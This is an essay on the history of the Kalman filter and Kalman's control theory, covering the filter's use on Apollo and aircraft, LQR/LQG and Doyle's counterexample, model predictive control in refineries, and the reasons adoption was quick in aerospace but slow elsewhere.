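The 16-unknown filter therefore used a deliberately inaccurate model, and its designers knew roughly how it was wrong. As a precaution they used what they called the epsilon technique, which gives extra weight to the latest measurement and keeps the covariance from shrinking too far. They admitted that engineers still had no firm general basis for choosing how much extra weight to give.

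One serious mistake was unintentional. While the aircraft was parked, any velocity the inertial system calculated had to be an error, apart from small movements caused by wind and cargo loading. The designers expected the filter to take about a minute to process each reading, so they decided to average the many readings that arrived in the meantime. The idea seemed so obviously sound that they accepted it immediately.

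Much later, the designers checked the filter and found that it diverged. Averaging the velocity measurements had smoothed the signal along with the noise. For example, if the platform tilts by 0.1 degree, gravity makes the calculated velocity rise by about 0.77 m/s in 45 seconds, but the average rise over that time is only half as much. The filter treated the average as a reading taken at a single moment. The designers kept the averaging but changed the measurement matrix, H, to describe how an average depends on the state, and the divergence disappeared.

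They also built a simulator of the aircraft, its instruments and its computer. They ran it first with only the errors that the filter modelled, and then added the errors that the filter left out. This separated faults in the program from the effects of the simplified model.

The simulator also exposed a numerical problem. To save memory, the filter stored each number with only 13 binary digits and a sign, so it lost any quantity smaller than about one eight-thousandth of the number it was added to. Early in the alignment, R was that small compared with H P H', and the computer produced negative variances within the first two cycles. The designers increased H P H' by 1% in the gain calculation, which fixed the problem but made the filter slightly less accurate. Potter's square-root method had dealt with the same kind of problem on Apollo.

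When the real equipment first ran in the laboratory, it failed to level the platform properly. The designers put large gyroscope errors into the simulator, including a 10% error in how far a gyroscope turned the platform on command, and got almost the same irregular pattern as the equipment had produced. They concluded that the filter was sound but the equipment needed calibration. Later tests with calibrated units supported that conclusion.

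In one simulated flight with unmodelled errors, the aircraft's eastward position error exceeded the filter's own standard deviation. The designers had expected this because the covariance matrix omitted some sources of error and they had chosen rather large errors for the test. The first flight tests confirmed that the alignment and basic inertial navigation worked, but the designers had yet to test several other modes when they wrote. They nevertheless listed rounding and the need for an "extremely accurate system description" as the filter's two main unsolved problems, and said such a description is seldom easy or cheap to get.

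### Why engineers could repair it

Engineers adopted the filter before they understood how it failed, and they could repair it because they had other ways to determine the vehicle's position. A parked C-5, for example, has a known position and no velocity. On Apollo 8, ground tracking exposed the error in the assumed level of the Earth's horizon.

*Development and Flight Tests of a Kalman Filter for Navigation* (Schmidt, Flanagan and Sorenson, 1978) describes tests of a landing filter on a Twin Otter, a small transport aircraft, over five approaches, landings and climbs. A tracking radar on the ground measured the errors of the Kalman filter and of the simpler filter already on board. The Kalman filter was somewhat more accurate but needed more computing.

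After the flights, Schmidt and colleagues ran the recorded data through the filter again on a large computer. They plotted the innovations for the landing beam against the aircraft's direction from the transmitter, and used the pattern to revise the noise model for that instrument. They also removed a bias in the barometric altitude. They then ran the same recordings through the modified filter to see what each change did without flying again.

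In 1989, AGARD's *Kalman Filter Integration of Modern Guidance and Navigation Systems* still described choosing a simplified model as the hardest part of building a practical system. One of its lectures concerns the Penguin, a Norwegian anti-ship missile with a fairly cheap inertial unit. Before launch, a filter corrected the unit by comparing its velocity data with data from the far more accurate inertial system of the F-16 carrying the missile. The designers treated the aircraft's velocity data as error-free and relied on field tests to decide whether this and their other assumptions were good enough.

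## Did state-space control spread as quickly as the filter?

Kalman also published a theory of control in 1960, using the same kind of state-space model as the filter. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, name the filter paper and two control papers as his three major works of that year. Engineers could check a navigation filter against a tracking radar or the known position of a parked aircraft. Feedback control is harder to judge, because they first have to decide what counts as good control.

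Aerospace engineers took up state-space control fairly quickly. It had little effect on chemical plants, where a different method, developed by engineers in industry, came into use in 1973.

### Which systems can a controller steer?

A controller changes a system through commands, such as the thrust of an engine or the opening of a valve. With a list of commands u, the state-space model becomes

x(k + 1) = F x(k) + G u(k)

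where G describes how the commands affect the state. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, wanted to find the properties of a machine that limit every possible controller. He compared this aim with Claude Shannon's theory of information, which gives limits that apply to any method of communication.

A state is controllable if some series of commands can bring it to zero in a finite time, and the system is completely controllable if every state is. To test a system with n numbers in its state, the engineer puts G, F G, up to Fⁿ⁻¹ G side by side and checks whether the resulting matrix has rank n. Its columns describe the effects of the last n commands, so if the rank is n, the controller can combine those commands to produce any change in the state.

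If the drifting craft has an engine that it can set once every 100 seconds, and it is at rest 1 km from its target, it can accelerate towards the target at 0.1 m/s² for 100 seconds and then brake at the same rate for another 100. Two commands are enough because the state contains two numbers, position and velocity. Kalman proved that, for a completely controllable system with n numbers in its state, a feedback law can bring any state to zero in at most n steps.

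Some failures of the test are easy to miss. If two identical ovens share one heating switch, the controller can change the sum of their temperatures but not the difference, because every command affects both ovens equally. Kalman pointed out that a transfer function can hide this kind of fault, since the terms for the uncontrollable part cancel when the engineer simplifies the function.

A digital controller can also create the problem. If it acts on an undamped pendulum exactly once every half swing, the pendulum's position and velocity only change sign between commands. Every command then pushes the state along the same line, so the controller cannot reach states off that line. Changing the interval slightly restores control.

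### Choosing the best commands

If a system is controllable, a suitable series of commands exists, but there are usually many. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, chooses the series that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations of the state and squared commands, using weights that the engineer sets.

In the simplest case, one quantity should stay at zero and each command changes it directly:

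x(k + 1) = x(k) + u(k)

Let the cost of each step be x² + 2u². Suppose that the lowest possible cost from the next step onwards is P times the square of the next state. The controller then has to minimise

x² + 2u² + P (x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −P x/(2 + P). With this command, the total cost is x² multiplied by 1 + 2P/(2 + P). If the controller runs indefinitely, the lowest cost from any given state is the same at every step, so

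P = 1 + 2P/(2 + P)

This is the Riccati equation for the problem. It simplifies to P² − P − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is P = 2. The best law is therefore u = −0.5x, which halves the deviation at each step.

From a starting deviation of 10, the total costs are:

| Law | Total cost |
|---|---|
| u = −0.25x | 257 |
| u = −0.5x | 200 |
| u = −x | 300 |

The last law removes the whole deviation in one step, but the large command costs more than the faster correction saves.

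For continuous motion with several numbers in the state, the total cost is the integral of x' Q x + u' R u, where Q and R are now the weights on the state and the commands. The Riccati equation becomes

−dP/dt = P F + F' P + Q − P G R⁻¹ G' P

and the best law is u = −R⁻¹ G' P x. The computer solves the equation backwards from the end of the period, because the best command now depends on the costs that will follow. It can do this before the system starts running and store the gains.

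Kalman dated the modern form of the problem to work by Wiener and Hall in about 1943. Bernhard and Deschamps note that Merriam solved a single-command version in 1959, using the correct Riccati equation. The earlier solutions mostly relied on frequency methods that were hard to compute for systems with several inputs and outputs. Kalman's solution, like his filter, could be computed directly on a digital computer.

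### Why the filter and the regulator share an equation

Consider a filter for a quantity that changes at random with a process noise variance of 1 per step, which an instrument measures with an error variance of 2. Let P be the variance of the estimate just before a reading. The reading reduces it to 2P/(2 + P), and the process noise then adds 1. When the variance has settled, P is the same before every reading, so

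P = 1 + 2P/(2 + P)

This equation is identical to the regulator's. P is again 2, so the filter's gain is P/(P + 2) = 0.5. At each step, the filter removes half of the difference between its prediction and the reading, just as the regulator removes half of the deviation.

This correspondence is called duality. For larger systems, an engineer can turn one problem into the other by exchanging the following:

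| | Regulator | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Law of motion | F | F' |
| Connection to the outside | G, for the commands | H', for the measurements |
| Q | Penalty on deviations | Variance of process noise |
| R | Penalty on commands | Variance of measurement noise |
| Direction of calculation | Backwards from the end | Forwards from the start |

Controllability and observability correspond in the same way. In lectures in 1968, Kalman traced the duality principle to his solution of the filtering problem. *Duality Between Estimation and Control* (1972) extended the result to systems with time delays. Because of duality, engineers can use software for one problem to solve the other.

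### Joining the filter to the regulator

The LQR law needs the full state, which instruments rarely measure. Engineers can instead give the law the Kalman filter's estimate of the state. This combination is the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller.

It is not obvious that it should be the best controller. An uncertain estimate might call for a more cautious law, for example. The separation principle shows that it does not, and that engineers can design the filter and the regulator independently, under these conditions:

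- The system is linear and the model is exactly right.
- The cost is quadratic.
- The noise is Gaussian, unrelated from step to step, and simply adds to the motion and the measurements. The engineer knows its covariances.
- Nothing limits the size of the commands.

If the noise is not Gaussian but the other conditions hold, LQG is still the best linear controller.

Suppose the regulator and filter in the two examples above work on the same quantity. With perfect measurements, the process noise causes an average cost of 2 per step. With the noisy instrument, the average rises to 3, but the best control law still uses half the deviation, now as estimated by the filter.

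The principle fails when a command can also improve the estimate. If the engineer does not know how strong an engine is, a short test burn may be worthwhile because it reveals the strength. The best controller must then balance learning against steering.

In 1964, David Luenberger proved a related result that Bernhard and Deschamps call the separation of dynamics. If the regulator and the filter are each stable on their own, the combination is stable too. This doesn't require optimal gains or any assumption about the noise, but the filter must have the right model of the system.

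### Early use in aerospace

Bernhard and Deschamps write that Apollo engineers used Kalman's theories extensively through a computer tool called the Automatic Synthesis Program, and that practitioners have seldom taken up a new theory so quickly in such an important undertaking. This is fairly weak evidence for the regulator in particular, because the two academics were writing more than 50 years later and were describing Kalman's filtering and control work together. The evidence for the filter's part in Apollo is much more direct.

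Other sources describe aerospace as the first field to adopt the control theory. *Control System Design*, lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström from Lund University, lists the space programme and aircraft design among its uses and adds that good models are often available there. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) says that LQG had a more immediate effect in aerospace than in chemical processing because aerospace engineers could afford to develop accurate models from physics. It cites a 2001 estimate that there may be thousands of real applications of LQG.

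The physics of a spacecraft in free flight is unusually simple, and the penalty on commands represents propellant use. A quadratic penalty is still an approximation, because propellant use grows roughly in proportion to the change in speed, not to its square. A designer who needs the lowest fuel use therefore has to adjust the weights or solve a different problem.

### Doyle's example

When the controller can measure the whole state continuously, the LQR keeps the system stable even if an actuator is weaker than the model assumes, as long as it has more than half the assumed strength, or stronger by any amount. With one command, the loop can also tolerate an extra lag of up to 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle, at the frequencies where such a lag would matter. Engineers call these allowances stability margins. These margins are smaller for a controller that acts in steps. In the earlier example,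 u = −0.5x becomes unstable if the actuator is more than four times as strong as the model assumes.

By the late 1970s, engineers wanted to know whether LQG had similar guarantees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) answered in a three-word abstract: "There are none." Doyle did the work for Honeywell's Systems and Research Center with support from the US Office of Naval Research, which suggests the question mattered to companies building control systems.

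The proof is a single example. A system has two numbers in its state and is unstable without control:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The instrument measures only x₁, with noise of unit intensity. The cost is q (x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the disturbance w has intensity s. The best law is u = −f (x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter corrects both estimates with the same gain d, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q), d = 2 + √(4 + s)

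Suppose the actuator delivers m times the command, while the filter is still designed for m = 1. If the controller could measure both x₁ and x₂, the system would be stable whenever m f is greater than 2. With q = 1, f is about 4.24, so the system would remain stable as long as the actuator had more than about 47% of its assumed strength.

With the filter in the loop, stability requires, among other conditions, that

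1 + (1 − m) f d > 0

With q and s both equal to 1, f d is about 17.9, and the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6% too strong. With q and s both equal to 1,000, an excess of about 0.09% makes it unstable. No choice of q and s gives an upper margin of 6.25% or more.

Engineers had often thought that lowering the penalty on commands or assuming more process noise would make a controller less sensitive to errors. In this example, both changes make it more fragile. Raising q has the same effect as lowering the penalty on commands.

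Doyle's example shows that an optimal controller is not automatically safe. The separation principle still holds, because it assumes an exact model, and many LQG controllers have adequate margins. But engineers have to check the margins of each design, as designers using the older frequency methods already did.

To remedy this, Doyle suggested making the filter less than optimal by adding fictitious noise to its model. The type of noise matters. Suppose the designer models the disturbance as entering only through the second equation, where the command does. With q = 1 and s = 1, the upper margin is still only 8%. With s raised to one million, the actuator can be about six times as strong as assumed, but the filter's gains rise from about 4 and 5 to about 47 and 1,046, so it passes on far more of the instrument's noise. Engineers later developed this idea into a method called loop transfer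 recovery.

### Designing for a wrong model

Other researchers put the uncertainty in the model into the design itself. Their field, robust control, grew quickly in the 1980s.

Suppose an actuator's response may differ from the model by a fraction δ at a given frequency. Let T be the size of the signal that returns around the closed loop when a signal of size 1 enters at the actuator. By the small-gain theorem, if δT is less than 1 at every frequency, the errors cannot build up and the system stays stable. In Doyle's example with q and s equal to 1, T is 17.9 for a constant signal, so the allowed error is at most 1/17.9, the same 5.6% as before.

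H-infinity control minimises the largest amplification at any frequency, whereas LQG minimises an average squared error. An engineer can use it to keep T small at the frequencies where the model is least reliable. Its standard solution still uses a state-space model and Riccati equations, so robust control kept much of Kalman's mathematics while changing the criterion. The engineer must describe how wrong the model might be, which can be difficult. If the engineer allows for errors that are too large, the controller will be slow.

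### Why chemical plants were different

Chemical engineers had a more basic objection to the theory. Alan Foss, who taught chemical engineering at Berkeley, argued in *Critique of Chemical Process Control Theory* (1973) that the theory was behind and did not yet address the problems that plants had. He rejected the common view that theorists were far ahead and practising engineers had failed to keep up.

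He described a methanol plant with at least 40 to 60 interacting variables. An operator who changes the rate at which gas leaves one loop also changes the fuel supply to a furnace. This affects the steam supply, the compressors that run on the steam, and eventually the reactor. One part of the furnace takes about 20 minutes to respond to a change in heat. Nobody knows exactly how much carbon has built up on the catalyst, and the amount drifts.

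The engineer can measure only a small fraction of these variables, often after a long delay. According to Foss, the most important decision is therefore which variables to measure, which to adjust and how to connect them. Engineers must make these choices before they can use LQR or LQG.

Foss also called the quadratic cost "arbitrary and often partly fictitious". In the scalar example, raising the penalty on u² from 2 to 12 changes the best law from u = −0.5x to u = −0.25x. Each law is optimal for its own penalty, but the mathematics does not show which penalty suits the plant. On a spacecraft, the designer can at least relate the penalty to propellant use. In a refinery, opening a valve may have almost no drawback until it is fully open.

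The Kalman filter did not solve the problem of missing measurements either, because it needed as many state variables as the process model, along with noise covariances that chemical engineers could rarely determine. Foss also warned that some optimal controllers could become unstable if one of their gains fell to zero, as might happen when a sensor failed.

He harshly criticized his own profession, noting that most published studies assumed perfect measurements of every variable and that many tested their methods on a reactor with only two variables. But he thought LQG could give useful guidance. He also praised the classical methods for single loops, where an experienced designer could find suitable settings by hand in a few minutes.

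In *Systems Modelling and Control*, Kershenbaum, Perkins and Pyle give a simpler reason for the slow uptake. The new theory came from electronics and aerospace, where engineers had problems they could not solve without it, but simple techniques were adequate for many industrial processes. The gap between academic and industrial work became a regular subject of debate. Slides published by CACHE, an organisation for computing in chemical engineering education, list Foss's article first among three critiques that shaped the discussion in the 1970s.

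### Model predictive control

Engineers at Shell Oil first used a new method they had developed in the year of Foss's critique. Jacques Richalet and colleagues in France independently described a similar one in 1976. Both were early forms of model predictive control (MPC). Most of the MPC history below comes from Qin and Badgwell.

An MPC computer predicts how the plant will respond to different series of future commands. It chooses the best series over a limited period, applies only the first command, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Theorists had described this idea in the 1960s, but industrial engineers made it work on operating plants.

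The early versions did not use Kalman's state-space equations. The engineers changed one input at a time and recorded how the outputs responded. Suppose a brief increase in heating raises a temperature by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 degrees in the next three periods and then has no further effect. If the change in heating is u, the predicted change in temperature is

y(k) = 0.5 u(k − 1) + 0.3 u(k − 2) + 0.2 u(k − 3)

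A lasting increase would therefore raise the temperature by 0.5 degrees, then 0.8, then 1. The model depends on the past only through the last three inputs, so they act as a state. But the engineers could get the numbers from a plant test without understanding all the chemistry. This made modelling cheaper, which mattered because each plant was different. The original form worked only for processes that settled by themselves.

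The other advantage was the treatment of limits. Suppose a tank is filling at 5 litres per second, and the valve can reduce this rate by at most 1 litre per second each second. Even if the valve starts to close at once, another 12.5 litres will enter before the level stops rising. A controller that predicts this can start closing the valve while the tank still has room. An LQR law that does not account for the limit may act later and command a faster change than the valve can deliver.

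Limits also determine profit. Suppose a furnace is more profitable when it runs hotter, but its temperature must not exceed 500°C and varies with a standard deviation of 4°C. To keep a margin of three standard deviations, the operator has to aim for 488°C. If better control halves the variation, the operator can aim for 494°C. Richalet and colleagues stressed that the money came from moving the target, because steadier operation was worth little by itself. They reported gains of $150,000 a year from one distillation column at a refinery and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns in a plastics plant.

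Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker published Shell's method in 1979 and 1980 under the name dynamic matrix control. The original version did not handle limits, so Shell engineers added support for them in stages.

| Method | Date | Model | Treatment of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic matrix control, Shell | First used 1973, published 1979–80 | Response to a lasting change in input | None at first, then extra equations when an input neared its limit |
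| IDCOM, Richalet and colleagues | Described 1976 | Response to a brief change in input | Checked during each calculation |
| QDMC, Shell | Published 1983 | Response to a lasting change in input | Included directly in the optimisation |
| SMOC, Shell in France | Late 1980s | State-space model with a Kalman filter | Included directly in the optimisation |

Shell's French researchers returned to state-space models because of a unit with four reactor beds in series. A disturbance in the first bed eventually affects the other three, but the usual MPC model treated the four temperatures as independent outputs. With a state-space model and a Kalman filter, the controller could use one measurement to improve its predictions for the later beds. Qin and Badgwell describe the result as nearly equivalent to an LQR with constraints. From 1993 onwards, theorists developed an infinite-horizon version with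 guaranteed stability.

Foss had written that theorists would have to close the gap, but engineers in industry did much of the work on limits first, and academics supplied the stability theory later. His main problem, the choice of variables, was harder. Thirty years after his critique, Qin and Badgwell still listed it among the questions that industrial engineers most wanted answered.

Qin and Badgwell also report that technicians and control engineers in process plants either had never learned LQG or considered it impractical. They think this may have slowed its uptake more than any technical fault did. Lack of training probably did play a part. But MPC also needed a computer, a model and much unfamiliar mathematics, and the same industry adopted it once MPC could handle limits and use models from plant tests. LQG's poor fit to the job therefore seems to explain at least as much as the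 engineers' education.

### How widely engineers use these methods

Companies that sold MPC told Qin and Badgwell that they had installed more than 4,600 systems by 1999, over twice as many as five years earlier. Refineries had 67% of the systems that the companies classified by industry. The largest controller handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs in a plant that made olefins, which are raw materials for plastics.

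The count has large errors in both directions. It leaves out systems that oil and chemical companies built or installed for themselves, and one entry could be a controller for a single variable or for an entire plant. More recent but undated slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers put the number at tens of thousands worldwide, still mostly in oil and petrochemicals and mostly with models from plant tests.

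The older, simpler controllers stayed in use beneath MPC, which usually sets their targets about once a minute while they adjust the valves every second. Most are PID controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) notes that PID controllers generally need no process model and are fairly easy to tune. It calls MPC the most successful advanced method in the process industries and a standard in several of them since the 1980s.

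State-space methods are harder to count, because a modern MPC controller may contain a Kalman filter and a form of the LQR without being named after either. Qin and Badgwell found that many commercial products still corrected their predictions more crudely, by assuming that the latest prediction error would stay constant. About 40 years after Kalman's paper, they urged industrial engineers to use Kalman filters instead.

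Kalman's control theory therefore spread quickly where engineers had a model they trusted and a quadratic cost that roughly described the job. Engineers in process plants had neither, and they adopted optimisation mainly in a form that used models from plant tests and kept within limits. Even in aerospace, the filter had an advantage over the control theory, because its criterion was the error in an estimate, which engineers could measure, while they had no way to measure whether the penalty on a command should be 2 or 12.

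## How short was the delay, and what explains it?

The length of the delay depends on which dates one compares. Engineers began testing the Kalman filter within about a year of Kalman's paper, but it took nearly nine years to reach the Moon. A Danish astronomer had already published a simple version in 1880.

| Event | Date | Time from Kalman's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Friedrich Gauss shows how to update a least-squares estimate | 1821–26 | At least 134 years before |
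| Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer, publishes a simple recursive filter | 1880 | 80 years before |
| Peter Swerling proposes a recursive method for tracking satellites | January 1958 | 2 years 2 months before |
| Kalman finds his filter | January 1959 | 14 months before |
| Kalman's paper appears | March 1960 | – |
| Kalman visits Ames | Autumn 1960 | About half a year after |
| Smith and colleagues finish the Ames report | November 1961 | 1 year 8 months after |
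| Apollo 7's crew use the filter for a rendezvous burn | October 1968 | 8 years 7 months after |
| Apollo 8 flies to the Moon | December 1968 | 8 years 9 months after |

Ames took less than two years to go from a mathematical paper to a working simulation of a lunar flight. The wait for an actual flight was much longer, mostly because Apollo took so long to build. In March 1960 NASA had no lunar spacecraft on which to use the filter.

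The delay to operational use was at most eight years and seven months, because Apollo 7's crew relied on the filter's solution. The usual end point is Apollo 8, which flew two months later and which Battin and Levine (1970), in *Application of Kalman Filtering Techniques to the Apollo Program*, call an excellent test of onboard navigation. The delay may have been shorter, because a military system could have used the filter first. Engineers were applying it to inertial navigation in the early 1960s, and McGee and Schmidt claim only the first publicly known application for Ames.

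### Earlier versions of the filter

Gauss's orbit problem closely resembled NASA's. In 1809 he used least squares to estimate the six numbers that define a planet's elliptical orbit. In a short passage in his papers of 1821 to 1826, he showed how the estimates and their weights change when one more observation arrives. According to *Recursive Estimation in Econometrics* (Pollock, 2002), other researchers ignored this method for almost 150 years. The statistician Robin Plackett rediscovered it in 1950, but hardly anyone noticed his work either.

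Gauss's rule assumes that the unknowns are constant. This suits a planet on a fixed ellipse, because the six numbers describing its orbit stay the same while the planet moves. The rule has no step for unknowns that change between observations, and it does not include process noise.

In 1880, Thiele was working on the distance from Copenhagen to Lund, in Sweden, when he noticed that errors in successive measurements seemed to have a systematic part that no correction could remove. He attributed it to small random movements of the instrument, which accumulated over time. Lauritzen (1981), in *Time Series Analysis in 1880*, shows that Thiele's model treated the instrument's changing position as a single state variable with process noise, and added independent measurement noise to each reading.

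Thiele's calculation used the reciprocals of the variances. In the notation of the Kalman filter, his two steps were

1/P⁺ = 1/P + 1/R

P = P⁺ + Q

where the P in the second line is the variance before the next reading. With the earlier worked example's starting variance of 4 and measurement variance of 1, the first step gives 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, so P⁺ is 0.8. Adding process noise of 0.2 gives 1, and the next reading reduces this to 0.5. These are the same variances as before. The new estimate was an average of the old one and the new reading, weighted by the reciprocals of their variances.

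Thiele had 74 observations, and solving all the equations together by hand would have been impractical. His method needed only a table of reciprocals and a calculator that could add and multiply. He also ran a second pass backwards through the data, so that later readings improved the estimates of earlier positions. Kalman's 1960 method assumed that the engineer already knew the two noise variances, but Thiele estimated them from the data, repeating the calculation three or four times until they settled.

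But Thiele's state was one number that wandered at random. He had no general law of motion linking several numbers, such as position and velocity, so he could not infer a speed from readings of position. Lauritzen thinks Thiele's contemporaries had little chance of understanding the paper, because Thiele assumed an exceptional knowledge of Gauss's methods and was "certainly not friendly to his readers". By the time statisticians could have appreciated it, most of them worked in Britain and the United States and did not look for ideas in an old paper by a Danish astronomer. A short account of the method did survive in a 1907 textbook for geodesists, who measure the shape of the Earth.

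Swerling's work was much closer to NASA's problem. He studied satellite tracking at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. His paper of 8 January 1958 proposed correcting a satellite's orbit in stages as observations arrived. In *Optimal Orbit Determination*, Wright (2002) credits the sequential method to Swerling, Kalman, Bucy and others. But engineers named it after Kalman, and RAND's own analysts called it a Kalman filter in a memorandum written no earlier than August 1964.

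Swerling argued in *Modern state estimation methods* (1971) that every result of linear filter theory is a special case of what least squares can provide. Harold Sorenson, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, likewise wrote in IEEE Spectrum (1970) that the Kalman filter is essentially a recursive solution to Gauss's original problem. This is a fair description of the mathematics but less fair as a claim about priority, because Kalman treated the general case of a moving state with several components, and Pollock is certain that Kalman did not know of Gauss's recursive method or Plackett's.

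Around the same time as Kalman, Ruslan Stratonovich in the Soviet Union derived equations for the whole probability distribution of a nonlinear system's state. The continuous Kalman–Bucy filter is the special case of these equations in which the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. Kalman wrote in 1960 that little or nothing was known about how to obtain nonlinear filters, so he had evidently not seen Stratonovich's work.

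Stratonovich's theory was more general than Kalman's but less useful to a navigator in the 1960s, because its equations required far too much computation for a spacecraft. A computer that divided the range of each of the six numbers for position and velocity into only 20 intervals would have to store 64 million probabilities, while Kalman's method needs 27 numbers.

Almost nobody worked on Thiele's idea in the decades before Kalman, so engineers were not slowly turning a theory into a product during that time. There is no sign that Kalman learned of Thiele's idea. He had to discover the filter again, and the quick uptake began with his paper.

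### How other studies measure delay

Two American studies from the 1960s reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research, partly because they looked back over different periods. *Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967), a study for the Department of Defense, traced the research behind 20 weapon systems over roughly 20 years. It identified about 700 contributing events, fewer than 1% of which were basic science with no application in view.

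*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), a study for the National Science Foundation known as TRACES, traced five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, back about 50 years. About 70% of the events it counted were research with no practical mission. Such research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, a period that Project Hindsight mostly left out.

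If either study had examined Apollo's navigation, it would have found a short delay, because it would have counted Kalman's and Swerling's papers but missed the work of Thiele and Gauss.

*Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) used a much later end point. It compared the growth of academic research with productivity in manufacturing industries, and estimated that research took about 20 years to affect productivity. An industry's productivity changes only after many firms have adopted an idea, which takes longer than a first use. The Kalman filter was also slow by a similar standard. Shell's French researchers put one into their predictive controller for chemical plants in the late 1980s, nearly 30 years after Kalman's paper.

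*The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpour and Jones, 2017) linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles through their citations. It measured distance mainly in citations rather than years, and found that connected patents and papers were typically two to four citation steps apart. Smith and colleagues were one step away because they worked directly from Kalman's paper. This unusual directness probably saved time, because nobody had to write an intermediate theory before Ames could begin.

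None of these figures gives a standard delay against which to judge the filter. Engineers were studying its use very soon after the paper appeared. The time to its first flight was less remarkable, and in some industries adoption took as long as theory is usually said to take to reach practice.

### Testing the proposed causes

A recursive estimator was available in all five settings below, but only Ames adopted one quickly. The entries are judgements, and some are based on little evidence, particularly for Swerling.

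| Possible cause | Thiele, 1880 | Swerling, 1958 | Ames, 1960 | Econometrics, 1960s–70s | Chemical plants, 1960s–70s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified problem | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Digital computers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some plants |
| Large funded programme | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who knew both theory and application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Few |
| Method already an algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
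| Cheap simulation | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, of simplified plants |
| Independent check on the result | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
| Older method inadequate for the job | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Uptake by others | Almost none | Limited | Quick | Slow | Slow |

The method's algorithmic form helped, but it cannot explain the difference by itself, because the method had that form in every setting. Sorenson, writing in IEEE Spectrum, gives it as one of the main reasons for the filter's success, since an engineer could at first program the equations with little understanding of the theory. Cipra writes that before 1960 practitioners were "limping along" with the Wiener filter, which was much harder to program. So engineers could use a theory that lacked a convenient algorithm, though with difficulty.

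Computers explain part of the timing. Thiele could filter a single quantity by hand, but updating 27 numbers after every sighting would have been far too much work for a crew. Plackett's 1950 version came before computers could process data as it arrived. But Swerling and the econometricians had computers, and their work still saw little quick uptake. Large machines weakened the case for the filter, because they could refit all the observations at once. The filter's advantage was greatest on a small computer, and Apollo's computer was tiny. Battin noted in *Some Funny Things Happened on the Way to the Moon* (2002) that the machine on his desk in 1988 was several orders of magnitude more powerful.

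Kennedy's deadline came too late to start the work at Ames. According to Schmidt's obituary on SpaceRef, Harry Goett challenged Schmidt to work on the navigation problem in 1959, and Kalman had visited Ames before Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961. The money that followed surely helped to get the filter into flight, but it had less to do with the theory. Kalman acknowledged support from a grant in his paper, but he later said that the grant covered a large, mixed group and had nothing specific to do with filtering. Model predictive control also spread through refineries without a Moon programme or a national deadline.

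Schmidt and Kalman already knew each other. Plus Magazine calls it "an incredible stroke of good luck" that Kalman, without knowing what the NASA engineers were working on, called in the autumn of 1960 to arrange a visit. Schmidt was also well placed to understand him. A catalogue on The Online Books Page lists a 1960 report on an adaptive autopilot by Schmidt and John McLean, so Schmidt was working on control theory that year as well as navigation.

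But one knowledgeable person is not enough to get a method adopted. Thiele devised his method for his own measurements and Swerling designed his for the satellites he wanted to track, but neither had much success getting others to use it. Sorenson thought Kalman had recognised the potential of recursive filtering and communicated it better than his predecessors. This is plausible, although Kalman had help from the more readable report by Smith and colleagues.

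Luck probably affected the date by a year or two rather than by decades. Swerling, Kalman, Bucy and Battin all worked on recursive estimation between 1958 and 1961, and MIT had been studying interplanetary guidance for about two years when Battin wrote his report. Although Battin drew on Kalman's work, several people were looking for better ways to process tracking data. Without Kalman's call, Ames might well have learned of a suitable method from one of them.

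Ames could test the method cheaply in simulation before anyone built a spacecraft. Chemical engineers had simulations too, but these often modeled plants much simpler than real ones and did little to get new controllers installed. Smith and colleagues at Ames could at least base their simulations on the correct laws of gravity.

Independent checks mattered more after engineers adopted the filter than before. The comparisons with ground tracking and the tests on parked aircraft helped them find errors and keep using the filter, but Ames committed to the method before it had any flight data. Aerospace engineers also took up the linear quadratic regulator fairly quickly, although they had no independent way to tell whether its cost function was right.

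The remaining explanation is the specification of the problem, and econometrics is the best evidence that it matters. Economists usually assumed that an economy's parameters stay constant apart from occasional sudden breaks, which gave them little use for a filter that tracks a changing state. According to Pollock, their reluctance to accept gradually drifting parameters partly explains why they took up the Kalman filter later than other statisticians. The first derivation to attract their attention, published by Duncan and Horn in 1972, used regression methods they already knew. The filter became common in applied econometrics only from about the 1980s, mainly for separating trends from short-term changes and for fitting time-series models.

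Economists also had less to check a filter against. Radar can measure a spacecraft's true position, but nobody can observe the "trend" in national income separately from the model that defines it. Chemical plants had physical states, but their control problems were poorly specified in the ways Foss had described. In both fields, people had to define the problem before they could use the filter to solve it.

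Swerling's case shows that a well-specified problem is not enough for a method to be adopted quickly. A satellite in orbit has the same six unknowns as a spacecraft on its way to the Moon, and its motion follows well-known laws. The most likely difference is that people tracking satellites from the ground could already do the job with batch least squares, which did not suit a small onboard computer.

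Ames differed in the same way from many chemical plants, where simple controllers were good enough. Thiele is the exception, because he had a calculation that the older method could not handle, but few people shared his problem and even fewer understood his paper.

The best explanation therefore combines several causes. Ames had a well-specified problem, including a limit that Kalman's method could meet and existing methods could not. The computer and the meeting with Kalman then made quick uptake possible. With five cases and at least eight possible causes, the comparison cannot show how much each cause contributed.

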